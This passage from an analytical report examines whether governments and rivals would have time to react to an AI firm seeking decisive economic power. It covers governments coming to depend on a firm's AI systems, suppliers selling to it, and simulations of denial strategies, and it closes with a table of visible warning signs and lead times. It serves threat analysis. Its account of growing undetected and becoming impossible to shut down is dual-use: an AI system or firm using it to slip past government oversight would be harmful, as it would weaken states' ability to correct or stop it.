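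A government could also come to depend on a firm's AI systems while attention was on its factories. If the systems did 1 per cent of a government's work and that share doubled every six months, they would do 64 per cent after three years, which is about how long a fab takes to build when construction is fast. Shutting down a system that thousands of offices could not replace would be a much harder decision than the June order, which was fairly easy to carry out because customers had alternatives. Willison, for example, received an error message with instructions to switch to an older Claude model. Even so, two weeks into the suspension the government let selected organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again.

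Rivals might use the time to sell to the firm. SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI and rents it computers, and a turbine maker has no reason to refuse a customer who pays above the market price. Each seller keeps all the profit from its sale but shares the effect on the balance of power with everyone else. Forethought expects American companies to compete similarly to sell new technology abroad, and thinks only a large government effort could stop them. Suppliers' willingness to sell would also help the firm's competitors, who could buy from them too.

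Sellers might hesitate if they expected the firm to stop trading with them later. Forethought gives the example of 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. A group of 51 could trade only with each other and outgrow the remaining 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. But most companies do not plan that far ahead when they sell equipment such as generators.

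Finally, a delay helps governments and rivals only if they use it. A government could spend three years training inspectors, finding second suppliers for its own systems and deciding in advance what would make it act, or it could wait for proof that the firm had become dangerous. Sytsma warns that by then the best time to act may have passed. In the simulations, moderate denial failed against most self-improving leads, and it succeeded less often the longer the follower waited.

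The argument that governments and rivals would have time to respond is fairly strong for a firm that wants to outproduce a large country, because the firm would have to keep growing for many years, in plain view and mostly on land that some government controls. The argument is weak for a firm that only makes itself indispensable.

### Signs and the time they leave

The table shows roughly how long an outsider would have between each sign and the firm's first useful gain, at speeds the industry has already achieved or expects. The range for data centres is the one RAND uses. A firm with a large cognitive lead might need less time, especially once its machines were in place. A government would also have less time to act than the table shows, because it would first need months to agree on a response.

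| Visible sign | What the firm would gain | Time still left |
|---|---|---|
| Permit, power and water applications for an advanced fab | Its own chips | 3 to 7 years |
| A large order for lithography machines | Its own chips | About 3 years or more |
| Fab tools installed and running test wafers | Its own chips | 15 months to 3.5 years |
| Reservations for large gas turbines | Gigawatts of its own power | 3 to 5 years |
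| A lease on a data centre nobody has built yet | More computing | 15 months to 5.5 years |
| Purchase of an old power-plant site, with generators available | Its first gigawatt | About 16 months |
| Gear makers building new factories for robot parts | Parts for many more robots | About 1 year in China, 2 or more in most Western countries |
| Purchase of a car plant to convert | A first robot production line | 6 to 10 months, then years to reach high output |
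| A bid for a manufacturer | Working factories and trained staff | A few months to over a year |
| Contracts to direct other companies' factories | More goods from existing machines | Months |
| Ministries or hospitals that cannot work without the firm's AI | Bargaining power over the state | None, until the state has a substitute |
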